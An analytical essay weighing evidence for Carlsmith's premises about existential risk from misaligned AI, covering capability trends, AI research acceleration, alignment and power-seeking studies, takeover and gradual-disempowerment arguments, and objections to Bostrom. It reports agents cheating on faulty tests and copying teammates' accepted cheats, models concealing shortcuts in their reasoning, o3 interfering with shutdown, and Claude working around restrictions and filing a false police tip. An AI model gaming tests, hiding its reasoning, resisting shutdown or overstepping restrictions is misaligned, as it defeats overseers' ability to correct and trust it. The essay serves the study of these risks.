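Some companies have begun to publish figures from real work. In *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents therefore succeed half the time on tasks that take a person between two and three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. Much of that difference could arise because METR times people who are new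 to each task, while an expert who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster.

The gap is wider when agents must be more reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

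This is a serious objection to the forecast that AI will do year-long projects by 2027, but Possibility has a deadline of 2070. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's rate the real-world horizon would reach today's benchmark figures in a year and a half. If it doubled only once a year, that would take five years.

A more important doubt is whether progress extends to work that a computer can't mark. Developers train models largely by rewarding answers that a program can check, which suits coding and mathematics better than choosing a research direction. The research organisation Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but those measures mainly covered programming and mathematics. METR's November report included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*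 (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at tasks that need judgement too. METR rated the best recent test designs as borderline acceptable, whereas those from a year earlier were clearly below the standard.

The evidence shows that people can build agents that plan and carry out many hours of technical work, and that match skilled professionals where a program can check the result. The Possibility premise requires agents that outperform the best humans at something that gives power. AI systems have arguably reached that level in parts of mathematics, where they have solved open problems, but a proof is much easier to check than a military strategy. The premise also requires strategic awareness, which METR's tasks do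 not measure. Anyone who rejects the premise now has to believe that something will block these further steps for more than forty years, so Carlsmith's original figure of 65 per cent looks too low.

### The singularity hypothesis

Some people expect AI to close these gaps abruptly by improving itself. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that defenders of this claim have not justified the growth it requires.

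- An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades, but by the 2010s this took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.
- The slowest part of a process limits the whole. If half of a project consists of waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, then doing everything else instantly would only double the project's speed.
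- Chips and power supplies face physical limits.
- Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on how these effects compare with the help AI provides. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability also doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling requires 50 per cent more research than the one before, the second will take nine months and the third less than seven. If each requires three times as much, the second will take 18 months and the third 27. In this example, progress accelerates only if each doubling requires less than twice as much research as the one before.

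When Thorstad wrote, nobody had good measurements of how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now provides some, based on eleven weeks of studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's news article on the findings, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), reports the central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

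The evidence also gives some support to Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

Other experiments have measured AI's help on single tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to speed up a training script using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold improvement. An earlier METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, suggested diminishing returns. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language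 model, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. At an assumed $150 an hour, each further 1 per cent improvement by human contributors would have cost about $2,500. The models matched human value for money only up to budgets of between nothing and $3,300, depending on the model. The strongest models in that comparison, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, are older than Fable 5.

People have drawn very different conclusions from the Anthropic assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it said it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because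 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. METR, by contrast, was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

Thorstad's case has weakened but not failed. AI now appears to speed up AI research substantially, which is the first step in the loop that the singularity hypothesis describes. But Thorstad doubted that AI's help would outpace the growing difficulty of research over many rounds, and one doubling of pace can't settle that. Still, the burden of proof has shifted somewhat, because anyone who expects the loop to fade now has to explain what will slow it and when. The possibility premise is less affected, since even a return to the pace of 2024 would leave decades for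 further progress.

### Incentives

Companies want agents. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent. When it asked separately about their team's staff, the median answer was 40 per cent.

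These figures should be discounted somewhat. They use list prices, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. The survey answers were hypothetical, and OpenAI sells the product. Its researchers are also likely to be unusually good at using agents. Even so, it would be surprising if demand were this strong only at OpenAI.

The premise is about systems that plan with an understanding of power, and it is less clear that anyone is paying for such systems. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of tasks that involve launching them and 25 per cent of tasks that involve writing the code that serves models to users. People still decide how the parts of the work fit together. Carlsmith's main doubt about this premise is that collections of specialised systems might do most of the work. That doubt would prove correct if it stayed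 cheaper to give agents small jobs and let people do the planning.

The trend is towards giving AI agents longer jobs, since their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months. An agent that manages a long project in a company has to predict what will happen if it asks for more computers or if a manager cancels its work. It would be hard to make such an agent useful while keeping it ignorant of who controls what. This is an argument about the likely by-products of useful work, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. A good test would compare two agents on the same long project, one of them trained without information about institutions and who controls resources. If the restricted agent did just as well, the case for Incentives would be much weaker.

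So the evidence of an incentive to build capable planners is strong. The argument that such planners will also have strategic awareness is plausible but mostly untested.

### Alignment Difficulty

Alignment Difficulty is about how hard it is to build aligned systems compared with attractive but misaligned ones, so evidence that AI systems sometimes misbehave is not enough to establish it. We also need to know whether the misbehaviour survives attempts to remove it and whether developers can detect it.

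Google described a training accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated how much it had improved.

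This is close to what the premise describes, because the training made a faulty system look better. But Google noticed the problem and gave it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. If developers only have to avoid one known mistake, alignment may not be much harder than building a flawed system. Avoiding that mistake may not be enough, however. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn to conceal their intentions even when the penalty applies only to their final actions, and that the concealment carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

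A second group of experiments studied agents working together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions told them not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task honestly. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

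Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work.

Vaid then changed one detail at a time to find out why.

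- A sentence telling agents working alone that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was enough for 30 of 68 to cheat. With an empty team record and no such sentence, only 4 of 68 did.
- Adding a line to the record to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent.
- When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left it in the record, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated anyway.
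- After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, though the new record was empty. The figure was 32 per cent for agents whose first record had been empty too. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared.

The acceptance label seems to work partly by giving permission and partly by showing agents how to pass a test that honest code always fails. A warning from an honest teammate greatly reduced cheating if it came before acceptance. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but one warning reduced this to 12 and a second reduced it to 2. Once the cheat had been labelled as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

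These results show that the same model can behave well when tested alone and badly in a team. That supports Alignment Difficulty, because developers cannot test every situation in advance. One result is evidence against it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this. If so, at least one company has found a way to prevent this failure while producing a system that people want to use.

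The 84 clean runs are only limited reassurance. A model that cheated 3.5 per cent of the time would still produce 84 clean runs in a row about one time in twenty, and a widely used model may face millions of tasks. The ranking of models may also depend on the test. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

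Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In larger networks, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The agents may also have been unsure what their instructions meant when the system accepted work that the rules forbade. For one older model, adding a note that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 per cent, which suggests that some agents were treating the test as a guide to what people wanted.

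Together, the studies show that training can hide a fault and that good behaviour in one setting does not guarantee it in another. They do not establish the premise that developers will find it much harder to prevent power-seeking than to build attractive systems that seek power. Passing a test dishonestly gives an agent no lasting control over anything. A study would support the premise more strongly if it found that several companies had tried hard to train power-seeking out of their models, believed they had succeeded, and were wrong.

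### Power-Seeking

Incidents outside the laboratory are more relevant to the fourth premise, which is about what deployed systems do. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken actions nobody intended on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and everyday work at the company. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for its internal tests.

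Working around a restriction could become dangerous in a more capable system. In these incidents, however, Claude seems to have done it to finish a task, and there is no sign that it kept any access or resources afterwards. Because we don't know how often Claude met a restriction and stopped, we also can't tell from these incidents whether it works around one restriction in a hundred or one in a million.

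Experiments can show how often a behaviour occurs because they record the total number of runs. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of the research group Palisade, gave AI models a series of simple mathematics problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

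This behaviour resembles that of the chess machine Omohundro described years earlier, which resists being switched off, but conflicting instructions may explain it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the model had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. A system that resists shutdown only because it has misjudged which instruction matters more is easier to correct than one that values its own survival.

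The same disagreement arises over many studies of this kind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" near a swan, and some people concluded that she had invented a name for it, but she might have been signing about the water and then about the bird. Another chimpanzee, Nim, seemed to produce sentences until his trainer, the psychologist Herbert Terrace, studied the films and found that Nim was largely imitating the people around him.

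Summerfield and colleagues think that scheming research risks repeating three mistakes: attributing human traits to systems too readily, relying too much on striking anecdotes, and working without a clear theory of what scheming is and what would count as evidence of it. They recommend proper control conditions and more caution with words such as "wants" and "pretends".

The criticism applies strongly to the false police tip, which was a single memorable event, and to any claim that o3 "wanted" to survive. It applies much less to Vaid's experiments, which came later. Vaid recorded the predictions in advance, counted behaviour instead of quoting suggestive remarks, and compared cases that differed in only one detail. Vaid also warned that a model's written reasoning may leave out the real causes of its behaviour, and relied more on the experiments with labels than on what agents wrote about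 permission. The definition of "cheating" does not depend on a motive, although the word suggests one.

This criticism is only partly reassuring, because Carlsmith's premise is about a system's behaviour and its effects, whatever the motive. Motives matter mainly for predicting what the system will do next. If an agent disables a shutdown program because its instructions are ambiguous, clearer instructions should solve the problem, but if it does so because of a stable goal, it may avoid shutdown in other ways once the instructions are clearer. An experiment can distinguish these explanations by giving an agent an opportunity to gain extra computing power, and varying whether the power would help with its task and whether the instructions clearly forbid taking it.

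Some tests have found no such behaviour. Google reported in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. A negative result counts against Power-Seeking only to the extent that the model would behave the same way outside a test.

The evidence shows that current systems sometimes act against restrictions in order to finish a task. The premise requires unintended power-seeking that does more than a trillion dollars of damage, and the recorded incidents have done far less. They fall short partly in scale, since today's agents have limited access and ability, and partly in kind, since no study described here shows a deployed system building up power that it could later use for something else. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for Possibility, and someone whose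 estimate of Power-Seeking rests mainly on such incidents should treat that estimate as tentative.

### Can a simple model inform us about extinction?

Better experiments would narrow these gaps, but there may be a limit to what they can show. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a model, such as a simulated world or a mathematical game, would need to include before we could learn anything from it about the argument for this hypothesis.

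Their example is a rocket that points directly at the Moon. Bob predicts that it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can leave out most of physics and still test Bob's argument, but it has to let the Moon move. In a model with a stationary Moon, the rocket always arrives, whether or not Bob is right.

The argument for extinction requires more of a model. It has four steps, and each gives a condition that an informative model must meet. The first step is that people will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of basic physics. The second is that a system with a badly specified goal has reason to disrupt its environment, since it could use almost anything as a resource. The third is that enough disruption would kill everyone, and the fourth is that a sufficiently powerful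 system could get around any restrictions.

- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" must arise from more basic parts of the model. If an agent simply chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm", the model has assumed away the difficulty of specifying values.
- The agent must be able to change or dismantle almost anything. A virtual office full of furniture that nobody can alter would not do.
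- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. A boat crash in a racing game is not enough.
- There must be at least one way around restrictions. The agent might act through others who respond flexibly to it, copy itself, tamper with restraints that are part of its own environment, or do something its designers did not foresee.

Two further conditions apply to any argument. Someone must have designed or chosen the model as a reasonable picture of the thing it represents. And if we want a proof, experts must be able to find strategies for the agent and show that they are nearly optimal. Experts can do this for simple Markov decision processes, like the robot choosing between rooms, but not for the real world.

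The conditions conflict, because a model simple enough to solve usually leaves out something the argument depends on, and each addition makes it harder to solve. The robot's world contains no people to harm and nothing to dismantle. Strategy games with skilled human players contain flexible opponents, but nobody can prove what the best strategy is. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that current scientific methods cannot detect the dynamics behind extinction risk, if they exist. Researchers also cannot safely test the hypothesis by direct experiment, because if it were true the experiment might kill everyone.

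Studies of current systems can still be useful. Kovarik and colleagues note that a model too complicated for proofs can still be useful for experiments. Researchers can also test the steps separately. For example, Vaid's agents could get around a restriction, which bears on the fourth step even though the experiment could not represent extinction. Carlsmith's argument also depends on a weaker claim than the hypothesis that Kovarik and colleagues discuss. His claim is about some of the systems that people deploy, whereas the hypothesis is about an agent with virtually any goal and unlimited power to pursue it.

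Separate tests can't show whether the steps would occur together in a system much more powerful than any that exists. This limit also applies to reassuring results. If a simulated agent leaves everyone alive in a world where it could not have hurt anyone, we learn little about what it would do in a world where it could.

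## Would misaligned AI be able to disempower humanity, and would that be a catastrophe?

Present AI systems provide little evidence about the last two of Carlsmith's premises, Disempowerment and Catastrophe. Nobody has seen AI systems compete with humanity for control of the world, so arguments about Disempowerment rely mostly on history, physical limits and judgements about institutions. Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe also depends partly on values.

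People can also lose power in several ways. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three.

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach has power over the players too, but they consent to it and benefit from it.
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build good everyday lives, with food, shelter and relationships.
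- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The disempowerment in Carlsmith's premise is closest to disenfranchisement, which could happen to people who live long and comfortable lives. Bales assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks whether people would then lose theirs, since this would not follow automatically. He concludes that people would suffer the most radical losses of power only if AI systems became extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

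The loss also has to be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and warn that evidence for one step towards such an outcome does not establish the others. Someone who shows that AI could cause a huge disaster or take over many decisions still has to explain why people could not recover from the disaster or take the decisions back.

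### One system or many

In the oldest scenario, one system gains a decisive strategic advantage, usually because AI improves too quickly for anyone else to catch up. Carlsmith separates the speed of progress from its concentration. AI could improve very fast while a dozen developers stayed roughly level, or slowly while one of them drew far ahead. He thinks disaster requires neither speed nor concentration. Chimpanzees have no say in how people run the world, even though no single person or government rules it. Similarly, humans could lose all influence while many AI systems competed and bargained with one another.

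To disempower humanity, misaligned AI systems would need ways to gain power. They might earn or steal money, run copies of themselves on other people's computers, pay or blackmail human helpers, or take control of automated factories. Carlsmith also lists obstacles. An AI system trying to hack computers would have to beat the defences in place at the time, which AI may have strengthened. Training a better system takes chips and data, and large industrial projects are hard to hide. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to a large organisation with good AI tools.

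### Is humanity too hard to kill or subdue?

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a 2025 opinion article in Scientific American, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND describes his team's attempt to find out whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and considered three ways AI might cause extinction.

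- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. There are too few to irradiate all the usable farmland.
- A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves.
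- Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places, perhaps near the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI could have them produced on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it.

The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause, though not impossible. An AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, get humans to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed.

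*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population. The example supports the claim that a conqueror can win by killing a small share of the population, but the German army had already invaded, and Allied forces ended the occupation in 1945. An AI system would also need some way to overpower resistance, and it would keep control only if nobody else was strong enough to remove it.

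Vermeer's calculations are good evidence that a quick extinction would be difficult. They are much weaker evidence against Disempowerment, because an AI that disempowered people could keep them alive and rely on their work. If it later became self-sufficient, it could kill them without having to do so quickly.

The Observatory also argues that a superintelligence might use methods no human has considered. That is possible, but anyone could say it in reply to any calculation, so it adds little on its own. It would be more useful to measure how much human labour it takes to run power grids, chip factories and data centres, since a hostile system would be in a stronger position if they needed less.

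### Would people respond in time?

Sceptics expect early failures to alarm people long before any AI could take over. Carlsmith calls these failures "warning shots", in which AI systems try to gain power but are too weak to succeed. He thinks the response could well be enough to avert catastrophe. Companies might recall products, and governments might ban some systems. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and people have refrained from cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons.

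But he gives three reasons not to rely on this. A correction may remove the symptom and leave the cause, as when developers penalise a system for lying and it learns to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which attempts would fail, so the warnings may become rarer even if the problem persists. Finally, some developers may carry on despite the warnings. Similarly, emissions remain a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about climate change in the 1980s.

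Comparing AI risk to climate change may be too gloomy, because the harms of climate change are slow and hard to trace to anyone. An AI that seized control of a power station would cause immediate harm with an obvious source, much like a nuclear accident. Competition is the more serious difficulty. If the safer way of building AI is slower or more expensive, careful developers will fall behind careless ones unless all developers agree to use it.

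Anthropic's decision to cut off live internet access for its internal tests in 2026 is a small example of one company correcting itself. The evidence against Disempowerment would be stronger if rival companies and governments gave up something valuable after an incident, and the same failure did not recur in more capable systems.

### Would other AI systems resist?

A misaligned system may also have to overcome other AI systems, some working for people and some with goals of their own. This makes a takeover by one system harder. However, systems that resist one another do not necessarily protect humans, who could be harmed in the conflict.

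Bales notes that cooperation among AI systems would depend partly on whether humans had anything to offer as allies, and on whether the systems could make agreements with one another more easily than with people. He also describes a more hopeful possibility in which only some systems care about human flourishing, but those systems set up institutions to protect us.

This helps less if the systems share the same faults. If most are copies of a few models, or their developers trained them in similar ways, the systems that people rely on for defence may fail at the same time as the attackers. Carlsmith suggests that one failure could also set off others. A misaligned system might behave well for years because rebelling is not worth the risk, and rebel only after another system has thrown human institutions into disorder.

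Vaid found that agents copied a teammate whose cheating had been accepted. This shows that bad behaviour can spread, but passing a faulty test is very different from joining a coup. An experiment closer to a coup would put agents from several developers in a simulated company, let one offer the others a share of stolen resources, and record how many refused and told a human. If agents usually reported the offer even when they expected to get away with accepting it, that would strengthen the sceptics' case.

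### Losing influence without a takeover

All these objections are about stopping an attacker. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control without one.

Their argument begins with why economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems cannot function without human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and for most of the past century about 60 per cent of output went to workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

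If AI does this work more cheaply, people are no longer needed for it, and their deliberate influence also weakens because they earn less and have less to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. Companies and countries that keep humans in charge may lose to competitors that don't. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

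Kulveit and colleagues argue that these parts of society might not correct one another. If people lost their wages, for example, the government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Relative disempowerment does not automatically lead to absolute disempowerment, and it need not be permanent. People with a small share of the world's wealth could still have laws that protect them and votes that count. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim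 that people would lose political influence as they became less economically useful.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret events and organise against them, sometimes before they happen. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the belief that AI will soon make people powerless could produce political movements and conflicts that change how societies use it.

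This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that the pressures on each part of society reinforce one another, and that a country that holds back may fall behind. This explains why resistance would be difficult, but not why it would fail everywhere and permanently. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but not to expect a good outcome, since the conflicts could themselves be very destructive.

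Replacing a sudden takeover with gradual disempowerment changes most of Carlsmith's argument.

| Premise | What the gradual route needs instead |
|---|---|
| Possibility | AI that can replace people in almost all kinds of work. It need not understand power, but it must be useful across a much wider range of tasks. |
| Incentives | Pressure to replace people that continues even after the effects become visible |
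| Alignment Difficulty | Nothing about individual systems. Institutions must serve people largely because they need them. |
| Power-Seeking | No power-seeking by AI. Competition must move income and decisions away from people. |
| Disempowerment | People fail to reverse the process before they lose the means to do so |
| Catastrophe | The resulting loss is catastrophic even if nobody attacked anyone and many people remain comfortable |

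Solving the technical problem of alignment would remove most of the danger of a hostile takeover, but not the danger of gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Anyone who thinks the total risk is low because alignment looks easy has to consider that danger separately. Evidence that AI systems seek power does little to support the case for gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements such as AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. High figures would show that AI had become important, but people might still be able to overrule it. Stronger evidence would be a case in which voters or regulators clearly wanted to take a decision back from AI but could not. If they regularly succeeded, even at some economic cost, the argument would be much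 weaker.

### Would it be a catastrophe?

A person could accept that AI will permanently disempower humanity and still reject the Catastrophe premise. Whether AI will do so is a factual question, but judging the outcome a catastrophe also requires a view about what makes a future good.

As Carlsmith notes, Ord deliberately left open how to measure humanity's potential, and the obvious measures have odd results. If potential is the value of the best possible future, AI rulers who could create a paradise haven't destroyed humanity's potential, even if they never will create one. If potential is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability, astronomers could cause an existential catastrophe by discovering that the universe is smaller than we thought.

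Carlsmith is sceptical that AI systems would create a good future of their own. One reason to hope they would is that all sufficiently intelligent minds might come to share the right values, but a program designed to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. Still, he does not think humans have a permanent right to rule, since AI systems might one day have just claims to political rights.

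So it matters which outcome the premise is about. AI might leave a world with no intelligent life, one where people survive under its permanent control, or one where AI successors flourish after humans are gone. Thorstad lists several positions on which a future without humanity would not be catastrophic, and these positions have different implications for the three outcomes.

According to one position, which he attributes to Narveson and Frick, the world is no better for containing happy people who would otherwise never have existed. On this view, the loss of future generations does not make extinction worse. The violent deaths of eight billion people would still be terrible, so someone who rejects the premise for this reason can have almost as strong a motive to prevent a takeover as someone who accepts it.

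Another position, associated with Benatar, is that our descendants might suffer. This could make a painless extinction seem acceptable, but it makes permanent control by indifferent machines look worse, since people would keep being born into it. A third position, the hope for wiser and more numerous successors, does not make an empty planet any more acceptable.

### Who counts as "us"?

Some definitions of existential risk can include successors to humans. Bostrom's covers the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AI, and Ord's "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents we create. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks what sort of thing we are, and therefore what would have to disappear for us to go extinct.

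According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism. If so, a purely digital system could never be one of us, however much it resembled us otherwise. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self, and our survival depends on the continuity of things like memories, intentions and character. Many people find this plausible when they imagine a surgeon moving their brain to another body, because they expect to wake up in the new body.

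Sauchelli imagines that the environment deteriorates so badly that people survive only by gradually replacing everything except their brains and nervous systems with artificial parts. Animalism implies that this would make us extinct. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree, in which case the psychological approach suits them better.

But that approach might also count some AI systems as part of "us". An AI could in principle be one of us if the right organisation of mental states is enough, whatever those states are made of. Digital systems would still be excluded if consciousness requires living tissue, at least on versions of the approach that treat consciousness as essential to us. Sauchelli doubts that present AI systems qualify, because he is not convinced that digital systems can have the relevant kind of consciousness.

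Even if AI successors counted as some of us, a takeover could still be a catastrophe. You would not survive as an AI that had none of your memories or plans, and such an AI might also be cruel. Conversely, an AI that was not one of us could still have a life worth living, as many animals do. Finneron-Burns prefers a definition of humanity that includes human bodies, partly because it may matter to us that human bodies continue to exist. Sauchelli replies that we would need a good reason why such bodily kinship should matter.

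Facts about AI can still change someone's view of Catastrophe, depending on their values. If digital systems turned out to be incapable of consciousness, a person who cares only about conscious lives would have to consider a world of AI successors no better than an empty one. Someone who thinks people must be free to choose their own future would object to permanent AI control whether or not the AIs were conscious.

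## Did the original authors answer the standard objections?

Bostrom answered some of the standard objections to the case for AI existential risk, but he only mentioned others, or answered them for a kind of AI that nobody went on to build. Critics often say, for example, that people could test a dangerous system before releasing it, or switch it off. Defenders often reply that Bostrom answered these objections years ago. A reader can check that reply in five steps.

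1. State the objection as a claim that could be true or false.
2. Identify the premise it attacks.
3. Search the original text for the objection, including under other names.
4. Quote the reply briefly and note where it appears.
5. Ask two separate questions. Did the author consider the objection? Does the reply hold for AI as people now build it?

The objection "We can just switch it off" shows why the first step matters. If it means that operators can cut the power to present AI systems, it is true and hardly anyone denies it. The relevant claim, which challenges Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise, is that the operators of a misaligned superintelligence could shut it down before it did irreversible harm. At the third step, someone who searched Bostrom's work only for "off switch" would miss much of his answer, which is in his discussions of self-preservation and "tripwires", safeguards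 that shut a system down at signs of danger.

Quotations also need to be read in context. In *Superintelligence*, "The smarter the AI, the safer it is" is a lesson that people in one of Bostrom's stories draw shortly before an AI destroys them.

### Five objections to Bostrom

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised most of the standard objections soon after Bostrom's book came out. His review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), praised the chapters on how people might create superintelligence but found serious flaws in the rest. Two replies compared his review with the book: an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, and Rob Bensinger's reply for MIRI, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*.

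| Objection | What it attacks | Did Bostrom consider it? | Does his reply hold for present AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the system first | The assumption that people would release a dangerous system | Yes, at length | Partly. Tests can mislead, but present systems often misbehave openly. |
| Switch it off | The claim that nobody could stop it | Yes | Not yet. Operators can still shut present systems down. |
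| Give it good goals | The claim that its goals could easily be alien | Yes, at length | Partly. Developers can state goals in English but can't be sure a system will follow them. |
| A very intelligent system would know better | Orthogonality | Yes, but briefly | Yes, as a claim about what is possible. It doesn't show which goals are likely. |
| Intelligence is not a single quantity | The expectation of rapid progress, which supports First Mover | Partly | Partly. Present systems have very uneven abilities. |

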